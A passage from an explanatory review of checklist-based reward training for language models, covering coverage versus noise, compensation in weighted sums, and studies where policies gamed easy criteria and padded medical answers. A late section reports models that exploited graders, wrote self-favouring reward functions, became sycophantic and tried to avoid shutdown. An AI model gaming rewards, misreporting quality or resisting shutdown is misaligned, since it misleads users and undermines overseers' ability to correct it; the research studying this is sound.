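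The ibuprofen question shows why this might happen. Applying the criterion "contains no factual errors" requires knowing that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine, but if the criterion is "warns that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine", the judge only has to look for the warning. Even a checklist that names every dimension of quality therefore needs someone to work out what accuracy and completeness mean for each question.

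That knowledge has to come from somewhere. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
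| Checklist written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Checklists generated without a reference answer barely beat a judge that saw the reference. Using a different model to write them helped somewhat, but the best result without a reference was 34.2%, from lists by GPT-4o. A model can't write a criterion for an important fact it doesn't know, however long its checklist is.

### Lists with more than 30 criteria

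The most ambitious attempt at breadth is a collection of checklists for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, build each list in three stages:

1. A model writes criteria after reading the prompt, a sample response and a set of principles. One principle is that the list should cover everything the user asks for, explicitly or implicitly.
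2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this separately. Another step merges their lists, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. The aim is for each model to fill the others' blind spots.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might lead to a stricter criterion about how efficiently the code handles an edge case.

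The third stage addresses difficulty more than coverage. A criterion that every sampled response meets gives them all the same credit, so it gives GRPO no training signal. The finished lists average more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing, and even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones they trained, scores only about 0.6 out of 1 on them.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet been taught to act as an assistant. They first fine-tuned it on high-scoring responses written by GPT-5.1, then used reinforcement learning separately in each domain. Its score rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench and from 5.2 to 74.4 on Arena-Hard. The HealthBench result is above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a far larger OpenAI model from 2025. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning produced most of the gains, reaching 66.2 on HealthBench and 65.6 on Arena-Hard. The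 gains are smaller when measured against the official assistant version of the same model, which scores 46.7 and 21.0 in its non-thinking mode.

Li and colleagues tested how much the more elaborate lists contributed by adding the stages one at a time and repeating the reinforcement learning on medical questions. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| How the lists were made | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
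|---|---|---|
| One model, without further guidance | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With lists from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but the simplest lists alone raised the model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 60.9, almost 90% of the total gain. Merging lists from several models, the stage most directly intended to make them comprehensive, added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other. The choice of judge mattered more. With the full lists and a judge of 7 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, the model scored 60.3 on HealthBench, slightly below the 60.9 it reached with the simplest lists and the larger judge.

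Li and colleagues also tracked the dimensions of HealthBench during training. Accuracy, completeness and communication quality rose together, which they take as a sign that the policy was not over-optimising any one of them. This is the most direct support for the argument that broad checklists keep improvement balanced. But they did not track the same dimensions under a narrow checklist, which might have produced the same pattern. A dimension can also improve on average while its hardest criteria stay unmet.

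Li and colleagues removed penalties for common errors from their reward, although Gunjal and colleagues consider criteria for such errors part of comprehensive coverage. The HealthBench score was 63.2 with the penalties and 66.2 without them, an increase Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference when they dropped theirs. Li and colleagues still penalise overlong responses, but with a rule outside the checklist.

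### Coverage or less noise?

A checklist could improve training even if it covered only what an overall mark already covers. Its score averages many judgements instead of relying on one, so some of the judges' mistakes cancel out.

Dash and colleagues work out the size of this effect. If a judge's verdict is yes or no, its variance for a given response is at most 1/4. For an equally weighted list of $K$ criteria, if the errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict $\bar J$ satisfies

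$$\text{Var}(\bar J)\le\frac{1}{4K}$$

Averaging eight equally weighted yes/no criteria reduces the maximum variance of the score from 1/4 to 1/32 if the judge's errors are independent. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so the reduction is smaller. The average also gives credit to responses that meet only some of the requirements. A longer list does not correct a judge that systematically approves incomplete answers.

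One test of checklist training used instructions whose constraints a script can check. Language models supplied the reward during training, but a script scored the final responses on IFEval, so a policy could not raise its final score by fooling a judge. The starting model, Command R7B, scored 73.9. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, training on checklists raised the score to 84.2, and training on a single verdict for the whole response raised it to 80.8. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, checklists gave 85.0 and the single verdict gave 85.6.

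The checklist's advantage therefore disappeared once the judge was good enough to assess the whole response at once. The lists were equally broad in both cases, so this result fits the explanation based on noise better than the one based on coverage. The result might not hold for medicine or writing, where an overall verdict can miss requirements that the prompt never states.

Writing is harder to score, but checklists clearly outperformed overall marks in one comparison. In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote an average of 5.48 criteria per prompt, covering both what the user asks for and what the user would expect without saying so. For a request to plan a computer's disk storage, an implicit criterion was that the design should allow for future expansion. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter judge raised its WritingBench score from 57.0 to 70.3 when the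 judge gave overall marks, and to 78.6 when the same judge used checklists. Human raters also preferred the checklist-trained version of Qwen3-4B to the version trained on overall marks.

The lists in this experiment were short, so large gains don't require dozens of criteria. But the checklists may not account for all of the gains, because half of the reward in those runs came from matching a target length. Chen and colleagues also found that checklist scores varied more between responses to the same prompt than overall marks did, which gives GRPO more reliable differences to learn from.

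### The missing test of breadth

One could test whether comprehensive checklists stop models from optimising only the easy criteria by training the same policy on narrow and broad checklists, with the same judge, weights and aggregation (the rule that combines the verdicts into one reward). A search found no such experiment.

The closest evidence is a small test by Gunjal and colleagues. A policy trained only on the "essential" criteria scored 34.9% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and one trained on all the criteria scored 37.2%. They conclude that a broader range of criteria leads to better learning.

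The difference of 2.3 points is hard to interpret. The paper does not state which form of aggregation the comparison used, and an apparently similar run with the full lists scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper, so more than half of the difference could be noise. The weights also changed, because essential criteria all count equally while the full list has several levels of importance. Removing those levels raised the score to 38.8%, more than any other change in the test. Even a clear difference would be partly expected, because HealthBench itself grades many kinds of quality. A single total also can't show whether the broader list improved performance on the hard criteria or just added easy ones that the policy could meet.

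Other experiments hold more of the training fixed but change the source of the checklist, which changes much more than its breadth. When Li and colleagues used newer models to write new lists for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, but the new lists also included criteria chosen for their difficulty. Dash and colleagues kept the 20-billion-parameter judge and compared three sources after 200 training steps. Lists written by the starting model gave an IFEval score of 75.1, lists by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 gave 82.4, and lists of the exact constraints attached to each prompt gave 85.9. The model-written lists sometimes missed a constraint or invented one.

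The checklist that best matches the final test is not always the best one to train on. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the source of the criteria and found that models trained on lists written by Gemini did better than those trained on the benchmarks' own criteria on four of six reported scores. It suggests that criteria can match a test perfectly and still be poor for training if they are too coarse or cover too few dimensions. This is a reason to expect breadth to matter, but the experiment didn't separate breadth from the other differences between the lists.

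*Rubric Dropout* provides more direct evidence on how much of a checklist can be ignored during training. Randomly ignoring 20% to 50% of the criteria at each training step did not worsen the results, while ignoring 60% worsened them slightly. The policy still encountered the whole checklist over many steps, so this differs from training on a permanently narrow one. The experiments used medical and science checklists from *RubricHub*, with more than 30 criteria per prompt, and a small training judge. As training went on, that judge's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell, so the long checklists did not prevent reward hacking.

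An average can also hide which criteria improve. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with about seven criteria each, written or selected by experts. The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Responses also became a third shorter, so the model was not simply adding text. But in an exploratory breakdown by type, based on only four groups of responses per checkpoint, the criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet.

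## Why easy criteria stand in for hard ones

A checklist can contain a hard requirement without making the policy meet it. Most checklist rewards are weighted sums, so a response that fails a hard criterion can make up the lost points by meeting easier ones, which researchers call compensation. Training can also only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and the policy may almost never sample one that meets the hardest criterion.

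### A fixed price for every criterion

If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the reward that a policy can expect on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{w_1p_1+w_2p_2+\dots+w_Kp_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that its response meets criterion $k$. One more percentage point of $p_k$ always adds the same amount, which depends only on the criterion's share of the total weight. In the ibuprofen checklist, a percentage point on the factual criterion (weight 10) is worth five times as much as one on the bullet points (weight 2). But if the factual criterion is twenty times harder to improve, the bullet points are still the better bargain.

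*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* illustrates this with two criteria that earn the same credit. One asks for the right decision about how urgently a patient needs care, which takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have. The other asks for a reminder to stay hydrated, which almost any language model can already produce. For a policy that maximises expected reward, there is no incentive to favour the first. This argument describes what the reward favours but does not prove that training will produce that behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies the same weakness, noting that a weighted sum lets extra criteria offset failures on essential ones.

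The reward for meeting a criterion is fixed only when verdicts are yes or no. A judge that gives graded scores might score good responses six points above bad ones on one criterion and two points above on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria then contribute unequal gains, even if the judge ranks the responses correctly on each.

### How a longer list can make it worse

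Suppose a developer makes the ibuprofen checklist more comprehensive by adding ten easy criteria with a weight of 2 each, such as suggesting talking to a pharmacist or reminding the user to read the leaflet. The answer that wrongly calls the combination harmless can meet all ten. Its reward then rises from 10/20 = 0.5 to 30/40 = 0.75, although it contains the same false statement.

The table compares it with the correct answer B from the earlier example, which includes none of the additions.

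| Easy criteria added | Wrong answer that meets them all | Correct answer that meets none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

With more than four additions, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. A correct answer that also met all ten additions would score 0.95, so getting the fact right still raises the score. But a policy that can't produce the fact can now get three quarters of the reward.

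Real checklists also contain easy criteria that earn nearly as many points as harder ones. One medical prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

The dilution can be temporary. Once every sampled response meets all ten added criteria, each gets the same 20 extra points, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's average reward. The advantages are then the same as under the original list. A longer list does the most harm while the policy is still learning the easy criteria, or if there are so many of them that the policy never meets them all consistently.

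### Criteria that give no signal

*CoCA* (2026) shows that the advantage of a response splits exactly into one part per criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it is

$$r_i-\bar r=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k}{W}\,(s_{ik}-\bar s_k)$$

where $W$ is the total weight, $s_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $\bar s_k$ is the share of the group that meets it. If all the responses meet a criterion, or all fail it, its part is zero for every one of them.

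The four sampled answers to the ibuprofen question show the effect. The figures below break down the wrong answer's advantage, in points out of 20, with and without the correct answer B in the group.

| Criterion | With answer B | Without answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | −2.50 | 0 |
| Completeness | +1.25 | +1.67 |
| Style | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| Formatting | +0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +2.67 |

The penalty for the false statement exactly cancels the credit for everything else, but only when B is in the group. Otherwise there is no penalty, because no other answer gets the fact right.

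If a response meets a hard criterion 2% of the time, the chance that none of eight responses meets it is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. With 16 responses, it is still 72%. In a batch of 64 prompts, each with eight responses and a criterion this hard, about ten groups would contain a success and so provide a signal. Even in those groups, the successful response gains only if it does not lose too much on other criteria.

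Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, tested whether helping a model with criteria it rarely meets improves training. When the model repeatedly missed important criteria, they added those criteria to the prompt and sampled new responses. They kept only the new responses that scored above the average of those sampled without the added criteria, and trained the model to produce them from the original prompt. Compared with standard checklist training, this raised average scores across eight benchmarks by 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The result fits the idea that progress on hard criteria is slow because models rarely sample responses that meet them, although the extra responses and an additional training objective could also have contributed to the gains.

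By the same arithmetic, when 98% of responses meet a criterion, all eight responses in a group meet it 85% of the time, and the criterion then gives no basis for preferring one over another. This happens just as often with a criterion that 2% meet, because all eight fail it. This limits the common claim that training keeps optimising easy criteria after the policy has mastered them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that criteria with unanimous verdicts are common in practice.

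A whole checklist provides no training signal if every response to a prompt gets the same score. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which updates the checklists during training, this almost always happened because the responses met every criterion, and hardly ever because they failed them all.

However, a nearly saturated criterion still has some influence on training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that the average score on an objective can be close to its maximum while scores vary within groups. Whenever one response in eight leaves out the bullet points, training pushes against that response, whatever else it got right.

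### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most detailed evidence that compensation does damage in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from Li and colleagues' collection. Each prompt had about 30 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of their scores. They ran GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt, and repeated the training three times.

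They then evaluated the policy with two scores, both using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reference judge. The checklist score used HealthBench's criteria for each question, the same kind used in training. The second score used held-out criteria, written by physicians, for whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

| Qwen3-4B | Checklist score | Score on held-out physician criteria |
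|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The policy got better at meeting checklists but much worse by the physicians' standards. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and its held-out score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early in training. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it on 300 prompts, the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

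The trained policy wrote about four times as much as it did before training. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the policy wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

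Language models assigned these scores. On responses that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement). Two judges also compared pairs of answers without seeing the checklist. Both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs where it chose a winner and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

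### What the reward paid for

If the reward itself favours shallow additions, this should be visible before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate a trained policy, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
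| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic of a criterion | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase provides a baseline for how much the reward changes when the substance stays the same. Relative to that baseline, deleting the key advice barely lowered the reward, while adding a medical term raised it considerably. If the two effects simply add up, an answer that loses its main recommendation and gains one term would score about six points higher than the original.

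Compensation does not fully explain the small penalty for deleting the advice. A checklist might have no criterion for the advice, or the judge might not notice that it is missing. The needless test is a clearer example of a gap in the checklist, because no criterion forbade it. The gain from naming an item best fits the argument about fixed weights, since this easy edit raises the reward more than the most important part of the answer does.

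### Ruling out other causes

Long answers, a biased judge or poor training data could also explain the fall in the held-out score, so the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Checklist score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily, trivial ones at zero | 32.0 | 25.3 |
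| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| One added criterion about suiting the user | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed the held-out score. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't show whether much shorter ones would score better.

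A strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, preserved most of the held-out score. But it also prevented most of the learning, and the checklist score rose by less than two points overall.

Changing the reference judge did not reverse the result. GPT-5.6-luna graded more harshly overall, but its scores also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8.

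To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the model on high-scoring responses from the same collection, without reinforcement learning. This raised the held-out score to 66.3. The comparison is not exact, because the fine-tuned model had better answers to copy, but it suggests that the collection does harm only when the checklists are used as a reward to maximise.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for compensation. The criteria kept their wording, but an easy one no longer earned credit unless the others in its group were also met. This change recovered about a third of the loss. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group and did slightly better, at 36.8.

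Adding one criterion to the ordinary weighted sum recovered almost as much. It checked whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user, which is close to what the physicians' criteria check. Compensation therefore explains only part of the decline, and a missing criterion explains a similar part. Mahmoud and colleagues observed a similar reversal and attributed it to failures that their checklists did not mention. The two explanations are compatible, because a policy does the most harm when it offsets its failures with additions that no criterion penalises.

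### Where the damage is smaller or absent

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. The table shows how often judges who weren't given the checklist preferred the untrained model, counting only pairs with a clear winner. The last column gives the change in a score based on four held-out criteria: whether the response deals with the main request first, fits the user's context, includes only helpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

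| Domain | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change on four held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Checklist training clearly improved writing, and both judges also preferred the trained policy in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. The judges almost completely disagreed on science. The trained model's science answers were more complete, but at most 1% of the preferred ones passed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's check for padding and repetition, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave completeness more weight than the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

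The criteria could explain part of the difference between domains. Medical criteria often require only that a response mention something, so they are easy to meet. A science criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't do just by naming it. In the edit test for science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. All four sets of checklists still rewarded correct material that no criterion covered, with gains ranging from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine.

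These explanations are tentative. The science checklists were also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria on average, and had graded and negative weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the checklist's design. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

Even in medicine, the result may depend on the training setup, and checklist training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at medicine. The checklist-trained Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower than the untrained model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key (62.6 against 65.2). Hou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists from Li and colleagues' collection with a weighted sum, but they used a different judge, and their model's MedQA score rose from 64.8 to 68.4. They did not score it on the held-out physician criteria, so it might still have buried its advice.

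### How far the hard criteria lag behind

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, examined easy and hard criteria separately. They describe criteria such as fluency and format reaching their ceiling early in training, while subtler ones remain unmet for longer. In one example, a prompt asked for first-person role play, and a fixed weighted sum ranked a fluent, detailed response highly although it was not in the first person.

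To measure the gap, they had the untrained model answer the training prompts and a judge score each criterion from 0 to 10. They called a criterion hard if its average was below 5 and easy if it was above 8.5. The table shows the average scores on general prompts before and after training with fixed weights.

| Model | Hard, before | Hard, after | Easy, before | Easy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
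| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 | 5.24 | 9.37 | 9.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.87 | 4.82 | 9.31 | 9.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 | 4.27 | 9.32 | 9.46 |

After training, responses still met the hard criteria far less often than the easy ones. With Qwen3-8B, for example, 36% of responses passed the hard criteria, compared with 88% for the easy ones. But performance on the hard criteria improved much more, by 1.5 to 2.0 points compared with 0.14 for the easy ones. On science prompts, the gain on hard criteria was between 2.3 and 2.5 points.

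The gains on hard criteria are probably somewhat inflated. Any criterion that scored badly by chance in the first test would count as hard and then tend to score better in the second, even without training. The easy criteria had little room to improve. In *Autorubric*, criteria for style and format improved most. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains on hard criteria, because that experiment sorted criteria by type instead of by initial score, and a formatting criterion can be hard for a model that has not yet learned the format.

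Importance weights did not direct training towards the criteria with the most room for improvement. When GPT-4o set the weights, the fifth of criteria with the least room received about 30% of the total. A requirement can be both vital and easy to meet, so these weights are not necessarily wrong, but they can leave little for the criteria a policy still fails. Huang and colleagues shifted weight towards unmet criteria during training, which raised the hard scores by a further 0.3 to 0.5 points.

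### Can gaming easy criteria spread to other behaviour?

A policy that learns to collect easy points might also learn to exploit its graders more generally. To test this, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) wrote more than a thousand examples for *School of Reward Hacks*. In each one, a user sets a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explains how the answer will be graded. The assistant then exploits the grading method instead of doing the task well.

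Models trained on these harmless examples also gamed tasks they had not seen before. They preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, fantasising about dictatorship, giving users dangerous advice and trying to avoid being shut down, but not every model did.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to discover an exploit for itself and may learn something narrower. Some evidence suggests that gaming spreads from one kind of task to another in reinforcement learning too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear,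 from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Results on more serious misbehaviour are mixed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with faulty tests and found that it became more broadly misaligned as it learned to game the tests. Other researchers have trained models to exploit coding tests and seen almost no broad misalignment. These exploits also differ from optimising only the easy criteria, because a model that forces a test to pass may not have attempted the task at all, whereas a model that meets only the easy criteria still writes a partial answer.

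## What long checklists still fail to penalise

A checklist with dozens of criteria can still leave many faults unpenalised. Most criteria test whether a response includes something, such as a diagnosis or a warning, and few test whether it avoids padding, digressions or false statements. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if the additions make the answer worse.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

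Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether an accurate judge prevents this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, using checklists from the collection that Li and colleagues designed to be comprehensive. A sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was fairly accurate, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria.

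The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Both comparisons produced a clear majority on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model with the checklist and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on 8.

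The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training on science prompts did less damage than training on medical ones. With the same training judge, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points, but the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. Ratings fell in both subjects with either judge, but they fell further with the less accurate one, GPT-4o-mini (by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science).

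### Things to include and things to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining problem to what the criteria require. They had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which a response meets by including something, and absence-based ones, which it meets by avoiding something. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often responses met criteria of that type.

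| What the criterion asks for | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
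| Nothing the criterion forbids | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The trained model's responses met presence-based criteria 14.9 percentage points more often and absence-based criteria 2.0 points less often. Given the weights, the first change added about 13.4 points to the average checklist score, and the second subtracted about 0.2. Even failing every absence-based criterion would have lowered the model's score by only about 4.4 points.

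Criteria that require a specific statement make up about half the checklist's weight, and responses met them considerably more often after training. But the largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. Responses included them more than twice as often, yet the judges' safety ratings fell slightly.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a good answer to a particular question needs a limited number of facts, which someone can list in advance, but there is no limit to the ways an answer can go wrong. For the ibuprofen question, a checklist writer can easily ask for the warning about blood-pressure medicine. But an answer could also invent an interaction with some other drug, recommend a needless test or bury the warning under ten paragraphs about painkillers. The writer would have to anticipate each of these faults to include a specific criterion against it.

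A general criterion such as "contains no errors" covers faults that nobody anticipated, but the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to find them. The verdict is also a single yes or no, so a response with ten errors scores the same as a response with one. The untrained model already failed most criteria of this kind, so most of them would not have penalised it for adding more false statements.

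The design of the collection may also have contributed, since none of the lists in this experiment had criteria with negative weights. Li and colleagues had left penalties out of their own reward partly because the HealthBench score was higher without them. But by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to presence-based criteria, so it is not a neutral test of whether penalties help.

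### Mentioning a fact and being right

A checklist can contain many factual criteria without checking whether a response is true. In the ibuprofen checklist, the completeness criterion is met if the response covers the dose. A response that recommends a dangerous dose still covers the dose, so a judge that applies the criterion literally will give it credit.

The factual criterion is stricter because it states the fact, so a false statement about the interaction gets no credit. However, it checks only that fact, and a response can give the warning and then make false claims about something else. Only 3.6% of the weight in the medical lists went to criteria that require the judge to verify correctness independently.

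Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, give an example from a model they trained on science checklists. The task was to calculate the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle. The model correctly calculated 2π, but then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It ended by repeating the correct answer. A checklist that covers only the method and the result would give this response full credit.

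### More claims and more false claims

The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. To see how this related to the checklist, the researchers counted factual claims in the answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They compared each answer only with answers to the same prompt at other points. Hard prompts tend to have both low checklist scores and many errors, so pooling the prompts would have hidden the relationship.

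| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

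Length could explain much of the 0.85-point fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more. An answer that becomes three times as long with the same error rate will therefore get a lower rating. The decline matters even if the model's knowledge is unchanged, because a patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more false statements.

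These correlations do not show that the presence-based criteria caused the errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Checklist scores and length both rose over training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The team also ran each training setup only once.

The same pattern is weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller fall fits HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the model did not train on those criteria, and the judges who gave these ratings did not see them, so their balance can't explain it. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

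### Changing the reward to test the explanation

Ryu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the reward and measured the effect. They used the same starting model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues but a different training judge. GPT-5.4 compared answers from before and after training, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for judging without a checklist.

The model trained with the standard checklist reward did even worse than before, winning only 3.1% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 9,195 characters. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered the question, ended with "Stay well!" and then started another answer, repeating this several times.

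The researchers first tried to fix the checklist itself. Increasing the weight of absence-based criteria raised the win rate to only 8.5%, and adding two general criteria about necessity and correctness raised it to 4.3%. A language model chose the new weights, so a larger increase might have raised the win rate further. Under both changes, each criterion still received only one verdict for the whole response.

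They then added a measure of precision, which a method called FORK calculates sentence by sentence:

$$P=\frac{\text{number of sentences that are both necessary and correct}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

A judge decides whether each sentence is correct. The method determines whether a sentence is necessary by giving each criterion one unit of credit and dividing it equally among the sentences that help to meet that criterion. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of the credit for it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each response.

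The reward combines precision with the ordinary checklist score $R$. In the simplest version, it is their harmonic mean:

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean of the checklist score and precision is high only if both are high. For example, a response with a checklist score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

| Reward | Checklist score | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
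|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Checklist and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The new reward kept most of the gain in the checklist score, and judges rated its answers more complete than the much longer ones from standard training. The win rate rose from 7.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. On science prompts, it rose from 38.6% to 61.5% with a version that gave the checklist slightly more weight. This suggests the missing penalty for bad sentences caused much of the damage.

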